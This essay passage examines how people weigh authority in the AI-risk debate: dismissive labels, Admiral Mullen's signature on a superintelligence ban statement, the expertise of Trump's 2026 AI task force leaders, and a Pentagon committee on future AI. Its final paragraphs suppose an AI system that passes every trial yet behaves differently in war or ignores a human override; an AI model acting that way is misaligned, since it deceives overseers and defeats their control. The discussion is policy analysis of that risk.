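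To call concern about AI risk a cult is a more definite accusation, and one that can be investigated. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that this concern had developed into a cult, and Sankar's word "theological" is a similar charge. Members of a cult repeat what a leader says, like the followers of Goldman's guru, and suffer for dissent. AI safety researchers do share meetings, employers and reading lists. But they also publish attacks on their own leaders, as Garfinkel did on Yudkowsky, and they disagree widely, with estimates that range from 5 to 95 per cent. Anyone who uses the word seriously should address evidence of that kind.

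People who are worried about AI also use labels for their opponents. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Max Tegmark compared those who dismiss superintelligence with characters in the film *Don't Look Up*, who ignore a comet heading for the earth. Astronomers in the film have calculated the comet's path, but nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI. The comparison therefore treats the disputed point as settled and makes disagreement look like cowardice or stupidity. People use "shill" to dismiss anyone with a commercial interest, much as others use "doomer", but a listener can at least check whether the commercial interest exists.

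People who fear one danger from AI can use a label to dismiss another. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that fear of autonomous weapons is a useful warning and shouldn't be dismissed as alarmism. They then set aside "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity" in half a sentence. They may be right to separate the subjects, because a weapons treaty doesn't need a theory of superintelligence. But they give no reason for the word "fantasy", which a weapons maker could just as easily use to dismiss the fear of autonomous weapons.

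Labels might also set off the reaction that Kahan and colleagues measured, because the audience learns which camp an opinion belongs to before hearing the reasons for it. This is a plausible guess, but no one has tested it for AI. Engagious found one way to soften such a word, which was to acknowledge in its second script that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants named films in response, then went on discussing the danger.

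### An admiral's signature

Institutions also choose whom to believe when they decide whose names to print and whom to appoint. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The best-known former military leader to sign was Admiral Mike Mullen, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the US armed forces, from 2007 to 2011. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did entertainers, clergy, politicians of both parties and AI scientists such as Hinton.

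Mullen commanded ships and fleets and advised two presidents on war. He left office before deep learning transformed AI, so he is a layman, though a well-connected one, on how a language model acquires its aims. But signing the statement requires little technical judgement, because it gives no probability of extinction and leaves safety to scientists. An admiral can reasonably say that nobody should deploy something this powerful before the people who understand it agree that they can control it, because he has spent a career deciding when equipment is ready. His signature is better evidence for that rule than for the view that superintelligence would be fatal.

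The statement doesn't specify how to stop a rival state from ignoring the ban, or who decides when consensus exists. Military experience might have exposed this weakness. Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knows a good deal about verifying what rivals do, and an essay from him on that problem would help readers more than his name on a list.

### Four lawyers and a task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The administration now calls all forms of AI "super intelligence". The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027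 if the period began with the announcement. Clayton heads the force and has three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of all four.

| Leader | Present post | Earlier work | Most relevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Corporate law, financial regulation, federal prosecution | Weighing intelligence about rivals, and regulating an industry that knows more than its regulator |
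| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Business executive at Uber | Buying AI and negotiating with its makers |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Judging technology companies as investments |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Lawyer in government and the Senate | Investigating companies that mislead consumers |

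All four have law degrees and none has worked as an AI researcher. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton has a first degree in engineering, from 1988, and helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice. The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The group is well equipped to write rules, question companies and think about China, but nobody in a named position has worked on detecting deception in AI models.

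Lacking specialist knowledge doesn't necessarily disqualify the task force's leaders. Ministers run health departments without being doctors, and a good chairman can hire people who know what he doesn't. Clayton may have gained some referred expertise as a financial regulator, if he learned to tell when specialists are overselling. The source of the technical advice matters more. Officials told the Journal that the task force would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk, so much of the advice may come from the companies whose products are in question. Two of the four leaders also have some history with the dispute. Michael publicly played down Coxon's warning while his department was fighting Anthropic, and Kupor spent more than a decade at the firm that Andreessen co-founded.

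Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make other risks easier to handle. As an intelligence chief, he can speak with authority about what a rival would do with a lead. But his office gives him no advantage in judging the technical question of whether being first helps anyone control a superintelligent system.

National-security professionals don't all share his confidence. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61 per cent thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached the maximum they would accept in pursuing American leadership. Of the 111 respondents, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy in some form. The president could have found a security official who was alarmed about AI as easily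 as he found Clayton.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is meant to forecast how today's models might develop into artificial general intelligence, assess how far rivals have got, and work out how the armed forces should adopt such systems while people keep the ability to override them. Its report to Congress is due in early 2027.

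Senior officers and the officials who run defence research and buying are strong on the second task and on half of the third. They know how to assess a rival's programme, and how hard it is to keep human checks effective once crews are tired and the system is usually right. They have no special skill at the first task. JASON's scientists knew far more about computing than most generals do, and their 2017 forecast for the same department expected deep learning to contribute only modestly to general AI.

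Assessing the override requires both military and technical knowledge. An officer can say who should have the authority to stop a system, how fast the order must travel and what happens to the troops who were relying on it. Only people who test models can say whether the system would obey, or whether it would behave well in every trial and differently in a war. If the committee fills its seats by rank, it will get good answers to the military questions but may not realize that it also needs to ask the technical ones.
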